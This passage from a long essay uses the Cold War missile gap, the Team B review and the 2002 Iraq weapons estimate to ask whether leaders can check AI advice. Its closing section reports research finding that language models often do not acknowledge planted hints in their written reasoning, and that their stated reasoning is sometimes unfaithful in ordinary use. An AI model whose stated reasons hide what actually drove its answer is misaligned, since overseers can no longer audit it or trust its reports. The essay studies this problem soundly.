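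The spending was some evidence that a system existed, but the failure to observe one was not. The agencies would see nothing if there was no system and might see something if there was one, so seeing nothing could only make a system less likely or leave the odds unchanged. Suppose the research spending led someone to estimate a 30% chance that a system was in use, and the agencies had a 50% chance of spotting a system if there was one. After the agencies looked and found nothing, the estimate should fall to 0.15 / 0.85, or about 18%.

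The panel also made the weaker claim that the chance of Soviet success was not zero. This was reasonable, but the agencies had also allowed for some chance when they said "little potential". No evidence has come to light that the Soviet Union could track American missile submarines across the open ocean.

### Critics and defenders

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence approved of asking outsiders to review the estimates, but in 1978 it concluded that the choice of members for the panel on Soviet objectives had "predetermined" the outcome. It also found that the panel spent much of its effort on old estimates, though it was supposed to produce alternatives to the current one. The agencies made things worse by sending fairly junior specialists to debate well-known and articulate opponents. Leaks to the press then gave the public a garbled, one-sided account. The committee had a higher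 opinion of the two technical panels, whose members and the agencies' analysts had learned from each other.

Senator Gary Hart went further and called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. Pipes's panel had made a similar accusation of politicization, claiming that the analysts who wrote the estimates sometimes seemed to play down the Soviet build-up because of its implications for arms control talks.

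Moynihan argued that choosing critics of the estimates for the panel made sense if the purpose was to find out why the estimates had been misleading. Someone who had wanted a similar review in 1962 might have picked analysts who had doubted the missile gap. This is a persuasive defence of using critics to look for mistakes. But it does not help a president who wants to know how many independent experts agree with the panel, because people chosen for their opinion cannot provide independent support for it.

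Wallop objected that the committee had declined to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union. He thought nobody could assess the quality of an estimate without asking whether it was accurate. He had a point, although in 1978 the committee could not have known how many Backfires there would be in 1984. A reviewer could already see, though, that one panel had been selected for its views and that one of its arguments treated missing evidence as a sign of success.

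In his 1986 defence, *Team B*, published in the magazine *Commentary*, Pipes presented the exercise as part of a change in American strategic thinking. By then an official could say, without attracting much attention, that failing to plan for victory in a war would be grounds for impeaching someone in his post. Moynihan had noticed the same shift in 1978, when he wrote that the panel's ideas had gone from heresy to respectability. This is good evidence that the panel's view became influential, but it doesn't show that the view was correct.

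The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credited Team B with changing how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat and argued that mirror-imaging still distorts American assessments of adversaries. The physicist Pavel Podvig is more critical. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), he argues that even a theoretical Soviet ability to strike first would probably have brought no real political gain, because such an attack was so uncertain and the American deterrent remained so strong.

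The regular estimates were also flawed. An internal CIA review in 1989 found that those from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces. Team B may have contributed to this, but the overstatement began two years before the panel met. On the pace of modernisation at least, the panel was pushing the agencies further towards an error they were already making. The complaint that the agencies underestimated the Soviet Union came largely from the missile forecasts of the 1960s and was out of date by 1976, so people trying to correct for those earlier errors could be misled by them.

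### Why one dispute ended and the other did not

New evidence settled the missile gap dispute within about a year of the first satellite photographs. Team B offered only a second opinion on evidence the agencies already had, which shifted the argument in Washington without resolving it. How much it changed the 1976 estimate is disputed. A newspaper reported that the panel had turned the estimate "around 180 degrees", but the Senate committee said this was incorrect.

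Whether a claim could be checked depended more on the question than on who reviewed the answer. A photograph can confirm that a launcher exists because it is large and stays in one place. Soviet leaders' readiness to fight a nuclear war could not be confirmed this way, because it concerned what they would do in circumstances that never arose. Each dispute contained both kinds of question. Satellite photographs showed how few ICBMs the Soviet Union had in 1961 but not whether its leaders wanted superiority, and the agencies still believed those leaders wanted several hundred launchers. Team B's forecast of 500 Backfire bombers was settled by waiting until 1984.

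Competitive analysis was still worth having. The technical panels improved the agencies' work because they dealt with narrower questions, where arguments about data could change minds. On Soviet objectives, each side could fit the same facts into its own account, and another twelve weeks would probably not have changed that.

### What this means for advice from AI

The missile gap supports the continuity view. In August 1959 a panel of leading missile experts reviewed the secret evidence for three days, and in 1960 a working group and a task force spent months on it. None of them could establish how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had. For a time, neither the president nor anyone else in the US government could verify the estimate. Leaders have therefore depended on judgments that nobody could check before, at least on some important questions and for some years.

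In the missile gap dispute, analysts lacked photographs, but people could follow the reasoning well enough. The estimates depended on visible assumptions about factories and the SS-6 missile, so when evidence against wide deployment of the SS-6 arrived, the analysts knew which figures to change. Someone who holds the new-dependence view can fairly say that a leader would lose this ability with an AI system whose stated reasons were not its real ones. A reviewer might correct the assumption the system had written down and miss the one it had actually relied on.

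Team B is a problem for the same view, because it suggests that people can follow each other's reasoning and still fail to resolve their disagreement. Pipes's panel and the agencies' analysts could read each other's drafts and question each other in person, but they disagreed about Soviet objectives almost as much at the end as at the start. Losing inspectable reasoning would matter less on questions like that one, but it would still matter. Anyone can find the flaw in the panel's submarine argument today because the panel wrote its reasoning down.

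Satellite photographs can check a machine's count of launchers just as well as an analyst's, so this kind of independent evidence would survive a change of adviser. It would be less useful if the same AI system both interpreted the photographs and wrote the estimate, since an error in its reading could then pass straight into its conclusion. (Second opinions from AI systems raise further problems of this kind.)

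The missile gap is a warning to supporters of the testability view that testing has limits. If an AI system had made the estimate from the 1960 file, a tester could have changed the assumed number of factories and seen within hours how far the estimate moved. That would have shown the president how little evidence supported the figure. But no change to the file could have revealed that there would be only four launchers, and no track record could have helped while nobody had counted the launchers.

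The submarine argument would be easier to test. A tester could add a report to the file that the agencies had searched for a Soviet detection system and found nothing, then run the AI again. The AI's estimate of the chance that such a detection system existed should fall or stay the same. If it rose, the AI would be making the same mistake that Pipes's panel made in 1976.

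## What could be checked in the 2002 Iraq weapons estimate

On 1 October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. A US-led coalition invaded the following March. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, found no significant stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme. In 2002 the agencies already had some of the evidence they needed to correct their judgement and could easily have obtained more, whereas in 1960 they had lacked the photographs that would have corrected them.

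Several members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for the estimate in September 2002, during a debate about military action, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the committee's 2004 inquiry report. The intelligence agencies had never produced an estimate of this kind devoted to Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, and they wrote this one in about three weeks.

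The table compares the estimate's main judgments with what the Survey Group found. The judgments are from the declassified text, the National Intelligence Council's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002). The confidence levels and findings are from the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of its 2005 report. Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, led the presidential commission.

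| Programme | Judgment in October 2002 | Stated confidence | Finding after the invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq is rebuilding it and could probably make a weapon by 2007 to 2009 | Moderate | No attempt to rebuild after 1991 |
| Biological | Iraq has weapons, and mobile factories to make more | High | Iraq destroyed its weapons in 1991 and 1992; no mobile factories |
| Chemical | Iraq has resumed production and probably holds 100 to 500 metric tons | High | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991; no credible sign of new production |

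The agencies were right that Iraq had missiles that exceeded the United Nations range limit. They also admitted, in the estimate's first paragraph, that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's weapons programmes.

### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, and they soon had samples from a shipment intercepted overseas. CIA analysts concluded that the tubes were for gas centrifuges, which spin at very high speed to concentrate the kind of uranium used in bombs. The Energy Department, which had most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely casings for an 81-millimetre rocket called the Nasser.

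The Army's experts on conventional weapons advised that the tubes would make poor rockets, which strengthened the CIA's confidence. But their two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's Nasser rocket. Iraq had declared the rocket to international inspectors in 1996, and the Energy Department had circulated a detailed description in August 2001. The tubes matched that description exactly, including the alloy and wall thickness.

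Iraq had probably copied the Nasser from an Italian rocket, the Medusa, and a CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's specifications. The agency rejected the suggestion in early September 2002 because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges.

It was harder to tell whether the tubes would work in a centrifuge. Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that centrifuges made with them could enrich uranium, but not well. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of these centrifuges to make one bomb a year, and it was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. The Energy Department pointed out that no country trying to acquire the bomb had ever run so many centrifuges.

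Every agency agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges, and the CIA told policymakers about this consensus. But being usable in a centrifuge is weak evidence that a tube was bought for one. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an analyst was initially 80% sure the tubes were for centrifuges rather than rockets, since Iraq had hidden a nuclear programme before. Suppose also that a rocket programme would order exactly these dimensions nine times in ten, and a centrifuge programme once in ten. On learning the dimensions, the analyst should drop to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%.

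Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, and the CIA called this a cover story. Iraq would have said the same thing whether or not it was true, so the statement could not count as evidence for centrifuges. Team B had made a similar mistake when it treated the absence of a Soviet submarine-detection system as a hint that one might exist. The WMD Commission concluded that analysts had built a theory that almost nothing could disprove.

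The estimate included two dissents. The Energy Department rejected the centrifuge explanation but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, partly because of reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Niger. The State Department's intelligence bureau, known as INR, disagreed with the majority view on both points. It found no compelling case for a revived programme and, in an annex, called the claims about African uranium "highly dubious".

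INR explicitly relied on the Energy Department's experts about the tubes, so the two dissents were not fully independent. INR also gave its own reasons, including how little Iraq had done to keep the purchase secret. At the meeting to coordinate the estimate, the National Security Agency and the agency responsible for satellite imagery sided with the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). A president who counted agencies would have seen that a majority thought the tubes were for centrifuges, with the government's main nuclear experts in the minority.

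### The informant known as Curveball

The judgment about mobile biological weapons factories rested almost entirely on an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball. He spoke to a foreign intelligence service, later identified as Germany's, which passed its reports to the DIA's human intelligence service. Between January 2000 and September 2001 the DIA distributed almost 100 of them.

The foreign service would not let the Americans question Curveball. It claimed that he refused to speak to Americans and, on several occasions, that he spoke no English. The WMD Commission describes one meeting before the war, in May 2000, when an American official came to check his claim that he had been exposed to a biological agent. The result was inconclusive, but the official noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and seemed hungover.

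The DIA's human intelligence service did not try to establish whether Curveball was truthful. It considered itself a "conduit" and thought that analysts should judge his reports. CIA analysts found the reports detailed, technically feasible and consistent with what they already believed about Iraq. Those checks were reasonable, but they could not rule out a well-informed liar.

In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite photographs showed a wall across the route Curveball's trailers supposedly took. Analysts speculated that the wall was a temporary structure Iraq had put up to deceive them. In April 2002 another service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of what Curveball said, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.

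Around the time of the estimate, the CIA division chief who dealt with the intelligence service handling Curveball asked that service's representative over lunch for access to him. By the division chief's account, the representative said that Curveball was "crazy", had suffered a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator, and warned that his service would deny all this if asked officially.

On 19 December the division chief's subordinate argued at a CIA meeting that nobody had properly vetted Curveball. A weapons analyst argued just as strongly that he was reliable. An aide to John McLaughlin, the agency's deputy director, had called the meeting, and he deferred to the analyst. At the start of his summary the next day, the aide said the agencies had judged Curveball credible "after an exhaustive review". He mentioned only further down that the foreign service might now be downgrading its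 own opinion of Curveball.

On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell described the mobile factories to the UN Security Council. He and his staff had spent several days trying to remove doubtful claims from the speech. The WMD Commission found no evidence that the CIA's leaders had told him about the doubts.

After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball had lost the relevant job in 1995. Travel records confirmed that he was outside Iraq during the fatal 1998 accident he claimed to have witnessed. When CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall.

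### The six checks in 2002

Anyone who compared the tubes with the rocket could see the evidence for themselves. Curveball's evidence was harder to check, because the Americans had reports of his interviews instead of transcripts. The CIA asked for transcripts in late January 2003, and three days later its station was still trying to get them.

The reports about Niger were much easier to check. On 9 October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome documents that supposedly recorded a uranium sale to Iraq. One dated a meeting to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that day was a Friday. The CIA's weapons analysts did not obtain copies for months. In January 2003 President Bush told Congress, citing the British government, that Iraq had recently sought uranium in Africa. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) immediately recognised the documents as forgeries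 when they received them.

Policymakers who tried to follow the reasoning about mobile factories would have been misled. The agencies attributed this judgment to multiple sources, but Curveball supplied roughly 100 reports and only three other people supplied one each. The DIA had declared one of the three a fabricator in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report, and analysts began using it again two months later. McLaughlin's aide told the WMD Commission he had recognised that without Curveball there was one other human source, "but not much more". Readers of the estimate did not get that assessment.

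Confidence about biological weapons also influenced the judgment about chemical weapons. One senior analyst had been starting to think that Iraq did not have much of a chemical weapons programme. Curveball's reports moved him and his colleagues away from that view, because they reasoned that if Iraq was making and hiding biological weapons, it was probably doing the same with chemical ones. A reader who saw two high-confidence judgments could not have known that the chemical one partly depended on the biological one.

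Leaders did question their advisers. In mid-January 2003 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked what evidence, apart from the tubes, pointed to a nuclear programme. The CIA cited attempts to buy uranium in Africa but left out INR's doubts about the documents. A DIA official who knew about the fabricator attended the meetings on Powell's speech but did not realise that some of the information came from him. If Powell had asked that official whether the information was sound, he could have received an honest but mistaken answer.

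The Energy Department gave a sound second opinion on the tubes. Other sources that agreed with each other were less independent than they looked. The CIA had relied on Army analysts who had not looked up the rocket, and at least one foreign service that supported Curveball's story had also been receiving his reports.

Comparing past advice with outcomes made the estimate worse. The agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear and biological programmes before the 1991 Gulf War, and analysts were determined not to be fooled again. As with Team B, they were correcting for past underestimates when the new error was to overestimate. UN inspectors provided a better check when they returned to Iraq in late 2002, because they could visit the suspected sites. The IAEA agreed with the Energy Department that the tubes were probably for rockets. The inspectors reported that they could find neither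 large stockpiles nor a revived nuclear programme, but their reports had little visible effect on the agencies' judgments.

Responsibility for Curveball was unclear from the start. The DIA and the head of the CIA's operations directorate both left it to the analysts to judge him. George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, resigned in the summer of 2004, citing his family, and received the Presidential Medal of Freedom that December. As of March 2005, the CIA had not published a reassessment of the tubes.

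### What Congress and the public saw

Anyone with access to the classified estimate could read most of the important dissents. INR's objection to the nuclear judgment took up two paragraphs at the end of the key judgments and also appeared in a separate summary for the president. The Air Force's intelligence chief doubted that Iraq was developing drones mainly to deliver chemical or biological weapons, and this doubt deserved attention because the Air Force knew more about drones than the other agencies. But congressional aides told The Washington Post in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read past the estimate's summary before voting on the war.

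According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, the CIA published an unclassified paper three days after the estimate, with almost identical key judgments but much less detail. The classified text begins "We judge that Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs". The public paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), omits "We judge that" from the same sentence and so presents the judgment as fact.

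The public paper mentioned that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but not that these specialists included the government's main nuclear experts. People could compare the two versions after the White House released excerpts of the classified text in July 2003. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* marks every passage that the public had not seen. Most of the estimate stayed secret. The National Security Archive (2004), a research group that collects declassified documents, asked for a copy and received 93 pages, of which 14 had any text.

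### Mistaken assumptions or political pressure

The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote a retrospective on the estimate for the intelligence agencies. His book *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) is based partly on that work, and *The Future of Intelligence* (Immerman, Betts and colleagues, 2023) ranks it among the classics of the field. Jervis argued that the agencies' main assumption was plausible because Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons, hidden his programmes and obstructed inspectors. In his view, the analysts' mistake was to rely on the assumption's plausibility instead of evidence and never test it. He thought better analysis would have made them less certain but would not have led them to the opposite conclusion.

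The WMD Commission came to a similar view. It found no evidence of political pressure, and every analyst it interviewed denied that pressure had changed their judgments. Over 12 years the agencies had not produced a single paper examining whether Saddam might have destroyed his weapons. Some human sources had told them before the war that he no longer had any, but officers tended to dismiss this as disinformation.

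Joshua Rovner, another political scientist, puts more weight on politics. In a 2011 essay for the think tank FPRI, he distinguishes direct politicization, in which policymakers bully analysts, from indirect politicization through subtler signals. He thinks the indirect kind began in the summer of 2002, when officials kept asking the same questions about Iraq until analysts understood which answers they wanted. He notes that the upper figure of 500 tons of chemical agent came from Iraq's stockpile before the Gulf War, not new information. Publishing the judgments then made it embarrassing to revise them when the inspectors found nothing.

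The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) compares the estimate with earlier assessments and concludes that the shift between them "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence.

The dates support Jervis's account of where the errors began. In 2001, the CIA decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. Its view of Iraq's biological weapons hardened between 2000 and 2001, as Curveball's reports came in. Pressure in the summer of 2002 cannot have caused either judgement. It is a better explanation for why caveats disappeared and why there was no serious review in early 2003.

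The analysts' denials are also weaker evidence against Rovner's argument than they might seem, because people may not notice indirect pressure or may not want to admit it. The Energy Department's analyst denied any pressure, but he conceded to the WMD Commission that his department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq wasn't rebuilding its programme.

### Using intelligence and depending on it

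Paul Pillar, who was the senior US intelligence officer for the Middle East when the estimate was written, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006 that the Bush administration had not based its decision to go to war on intelligence about Iraq's weapons. He recalled that no administration policymaker asked him for an assessment of Iraq until a year into the war. The fact that senators requested the 2002 estimate supports his argument but does not prove it, since officials had been reading other reports on Iraq for months, including items in the President's Daily Brief.

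If Pillar is right, the president used the estimate more than he depended on it. The British government provides a clear example. Rovner quotes a member of the prime minister's communications staff who, while preparing a public dossier on Iraq, wrote, "The more we advertise that unsupported assertions…come from intelligence, the better." He expected secrecy to make the claims more persuasive, because readers would assume the agencies knew more than they could publish.

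Members of Congress and Powell did depend on the intelligence. Congress had to vote on the war in October 2002 and could not inspect Iraqi factories, and Powell put his reputation behind claims he could not verify. Even when a leader has already decided and does not need a judgment to be checkable, the people that leader wants to persuade still need to be able to check it.

By contrast, RUSI's *Missing Intelligence*, a commentary by Dan Lomas and Matthew Savill, concludes that intelligence had little influence on the decision to attack Iran in February 2026. It draws on press reports that the CIA had warned that hardliners could replace Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, if he were killed. US officials reportedly thought Israeli plans to topple the regime were "detached from reality". Intelligence was still essential to the attack itself, and the CIA had reportedly located Khamenei precisely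 before the strike that killed him.

Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* (2026) makes a similar argument. It describes how Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, told President Trump in early February that force could quickly shatter Iran's military and might bring down the regime. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, reportedly called the idea of regime change "farcical", and Secretary of State Marco Rubio was blunter, but Trump went ahead.

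Both accounts are opinion pieces that rely heavily on leaks, and officials who disagreed with the decision had a reason to make their warnings sound clear. If the reports are accurate, the agencies were wrong in 2002 and gave policymakers a conclusion that suited them, while in 2026 they were largely right and the president preferred another view. He still depended on others, because he could verify neither Netanyahu's prediction nor the CIA's.

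### What the inquiries found and what changed

Investigators could reconstruct much of what had gone wrong over Iraq. The WMD Commission had access to all the documents the agencies had used, including items from the President's Daily Brief. Its members and staff interviewed hundreds of current and former officials. Kerr (2004), in *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, reports that the Senate inquiry's report ran to more than 500 pages. The inquiry found that the main judgments were either overstated or unsupported by the underlying reports.

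Using emails and drafts, the Commission could trace the doubts about Curveball from office to office and see that they became milder as they moved up the hierarchy. Officials' memories were less reliable. The division chief said he had warned McLaughlin that Curveball might be a fabricator, and that McLaughlin had replied, "Oh my! I hope that's not true." McLaughlin did not remember any such meeting. The division chief also recalled telling Tenet, the night before Powell's speech, about problems with the foreign service's reporting. Tenet denied this. The Commission was confident that some version of the doubts had reached McLaughlin but could not establish how much he had been told.

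In December 2004 Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence to oversee all the intelligence agencies, a task that had been part of the CIA director's job. The September 11 attacks were at least as important a reason as Iraq. The same law required the agencies to set up ways of producing alternative analysis. Common analytic standards followed and are now set out in Directive 203. The DIA began to reissue a fabricator's old reports with a warning or recall notice attached, so that analysts would no longer have to remember which sources had fabricated information. But in 2005 the agencies still had no electronic way to trace which finished papers relied on a given source.

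The WMD Commission also wanted permanent groups whose job would be to argue against the prevailing view, and said they "must be licensed to be troublesome". It added that these groups should not argue only for a harder line than the agencies took, which it considered a flaw of Team B.

### Judgments that people could have checked

The Iraq estimate gives the continuity view only limited support. Bush, Powell and the members of Congress could not verify it personally, but other people could check important parts of it. The Energy Department checked the tubes and reached the right answer, and CIA officers had good reasons to doubt Curveball before the war. The estimate was wrong on both points because others ignored the results of checks or decided not to make them.

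One part of the problem was closer to the missile gap, because before the inspectors returned, nobody in Washington could have verified whether Iraq had banned weapons. The head of the Iraq Survey Group thought that only six or seven senior officials were likely to have known of Saddam's decision to halt his weapons programmes. Saddam waited until late 2002 to tell his own generals that Iraq had no banned weapons, and some of them still doubted it. Even excellent analysts would probably have concluded that Iraq had some, though they would have been less confident and made clear how thin the evidence was.

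People who defend AI advice by pointing out that the agencies were wrong about Iraq are therefore comparing it with agencies that neglected their own checks. The fairer comparison is with what those agencies could have found out by looking up a rocket's dimensions or heeding a satellite photograph of a wall. The case is also a problem for people who value human advice because others can inspect the reasoning behind it. Colleagues could inspect the analysts' reasoning for more than a year, and some found the flaws, but Powell still gave his speech without knowing about the doubts over Curveball.

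## Whether an AI's reasoning is harder to inspect than an analyst's

Before the Iraq war, the Energy Department's experts could dispute the CIA analysts' arguments about the aluminium tubes, but they could not tell whether those arguments had led the analysts to their conclusion or whether the analysts had found them later to defend it. The same uncertainty arises with an AI system. If it writes that a missile test is likely because fuel has reached the launch site, it may have reached that answer because of the fuel or because a line in its instructions mentions what the president expects.

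Researchers who study language models call an explanation faithful to the degree that it reports what actually produced the answer. Psychologists were testing people's explanations for much the same property decades earlier.

### How well people know what moved them

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the thinking behind their judgments. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a store judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

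In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later did a word-association task. Students who had learned "ocean" and "moon", for example, were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, learning such pairs doubled the frequency of the related answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said their mother used Tide, or they liked the box.

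Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach both at once. Once they were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set one cord swinging. They typically thought of tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum within 45 seconds of his hint. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even when he pressed them. Some had earlier seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord. All of them credited that one and denied that the real hint had helped.

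Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own judgments much as an outsider would, by asking what could plausibly have caused them. Such explanations are right when the real cause is plausible and easy to notice. If fuel deliveries persuaded an analyst that a missile test was coming, she will probably say so, because fuel is an obvious reason. She is less likely to realise that she gave a report extra weight because it was on top of the file.

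The studies do not show how often people misreport their reasons in ordinary life, because Nisbett and Wilson deliberately chose situations where they expected people to be wrong.

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to catch people giving false reasons for their choices. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch at the time in only 46 of 354 such trials, or 13%. The figure was at most 26% when it included people who said afterwards that they had noticed.

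Some of the reasons could not have been true, such as those that cited features only the wrong face had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair. Independent raters found that people explained the swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as the real ones.

The experiment shows that people can sincerely explain a choice they never made. It does not show that their explanations of real choices are false, but it does mean that a listener cannot rely on confidence and detail to tell the two kinds of explanation apart. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports that many people still miss such swaps after researchers account for attention and engagement. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) remarked in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps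 the most cited in recent consciousness research, yet no experimental programme had continued its work. The article's fame is therefore a poor guide to how much evidence supported it.

### Experts and their evidence

Richards Heuer, a CIA officer, brought research of this kind to intelligence analysts. His book chapter *Do You Really Need More Information?*, published by the CIA in 1999, describes an experiment in which stock market analysts predicted the long-term growth of 50 securities from figures such as earnings and dividend yield. They then explained how much weight they had given each figure. A statistical model built from their predictions gave a more accurate account of how they had decided than their own explanations did. Heuer counted at least eight studies of this type, including one on the economic growth of poor countries. The experts thought they were weighing many factors,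 but a few accounted for most of the result.

The same chapter describes a study in which eight experienced racing handicappers each predicted 40 races with 5, 10, 20 and then 40 items of information about every horse. Their average accuracy did not change with more information, but their confidence rose steadily. An analyst who lists nine reasons to expect a missile test may have relied on only two, and the other seven may likewise have made her more confident without making her more accurate.

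None of the experts in these experiments was an intelligence analyst. In the preface to the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer explained that he had selected the findings that seemed most relevant to intelligence work and put them into language analysts could understand. A statistical model fitted to a person's decisions also has an advantage in describing them.

More recent evidence is more favorable to human self-knowledge. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies with 1,144 people in total. In the main studies, each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. Every option had nine attributes, such as a home's size or the quality of a film's plot. Participants then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them, and the researchers compared these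 reports with the attribute weights that best fitted the participants' choices.

The average correlation between the two was 0.80 and 0.86 in the studies about homes and 0.57 in the one about films (1 would be a perfect match). About half the people choosing homes had used only one attribute, which made their weights easier to describe, but without them the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. Participants also described their own weights more accurately than did other people who had seen all their choices. This is evidence against Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people know their reasons only as an outsider would.

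Morris and colleagues think that older research underestimated how well people know their own reasoning because it assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them up, which only 40% of their participants did. The two sets of findings are also compatible, since Morris's participants could see every attribute, clearly labelled, but nobody told the people comparing stockings that position was a factor. An analyst may therefore know fairly well how she weighed the satellite photographs against the intercepts, yet fail to notice that a colleague's remark at lunch influenced her. Even her knowledge of how she weighed the evidence is uncertain, because Morris's participants were choosing what they liked and reported on it right afterwards, whereas an analyst works out what is true over several weeks.

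### Whether a model's written reasoning reports the cause

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) explains how a chain of thought can mislead despite being written before the answer and kept on the record. In faithful reasoning, the prompt shapes the written steps and the steps shape the answer. But the prompt can also influence the answer directly. The written steps may then look sufficient and agree with the answer, even though the model would have given the same answer without them.

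Researchers test for this by planting hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. When the model switches to that answer, they check whether its written reasoning acknowledges the hint. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, in 39%. Their developers have since replaced both models.

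Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a larger version with 12 models whose weights are public, some of them released as late as early 2026. In 10,276 cases the hint changed the answer, and the reasoning acknowledged it in 69.7% of them. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models were not clearly better. The rate also depended on the hint and on the method of scoring:

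| Hint in the prompt | Acknowledged, according to one AI judge | Acknowledged, according to keywords and a panel of AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
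| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods' results differ most when the prompt includes the professor's opinion. The keyword search counted any reasoning that mentioned the opinion, while the AI judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. A model can mention the opinion and then argue for the same answer on other grounds. The mention would still help a reviewer, who would at least learn that the opinion was in the prompt. In intelligence work, the equivalent would be a prompt that mentions what the secretary of state thinks about the missile test.

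DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, nearly twice its result in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge defined acknowledgment more broadly, and that the model may have changed in the meantime. So the difference between the 2025 and 2026 results is not good evidence that reasoning has become more faithful.

A reader learns much less from the final answer than from the reasoning. In a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the 12 models' reasoning records but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A president's staff would miss most of these influences if they received only the final answer, so they should ask for the reasoning as well.

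A model's stated reasoning can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for models that give the same answer to contradictory questions and justify it with different arguments. A model might agree that country A has more launchers than country B, then agree that B has more than A, and give a plausible argument each time. Models that write out long reasoning were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. OpenAI has reported that reasoning is harder to monitor in GPT-6 Astra, its 2026 flagship model.

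Young's 69.7% is higher than the share of people who recognised the influence in the word-pair and cord experiments, which was a third or less, but the tests are too different to show that models explain themselves better than people do. Young's hints were explicit sentences that stayed in the models' input while they wrote their reasoning, whereas the students had to identify a subtle influence afterwards. A fairer test would be to give analysts and a model the same missile file, with the same sentence planted in it, and ask them all to write down their reasoning as they worked.

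*Self-Interpretability* (2025) describes a machine counterpart to the study of homes and films. Researchers trained models to choose between options, such as two condos, according to particular weights. They worked out from 5,000 choices which weights the models were really using and asked the models to report them. To rule out lucky guesses based on what people usually care about, they put the same questions to models without this training. They concluded that models can describe the complex internal processes behind their decisions. Both people and models, then, are sometimes right about their own reasons.

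### What interpretability can read

Interpretability research tries to read an AI system's reasoning from its internal computations. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced some of these computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model that is now old. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), describes how the model added 36 and 59. One path through the model estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1.

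Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing the calculations. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people give the explanation that sounds right for someone in their position. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* later found another unfamiliar method in a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, which adds by manipulating circular representations of numbers, much like positions on a clock face.

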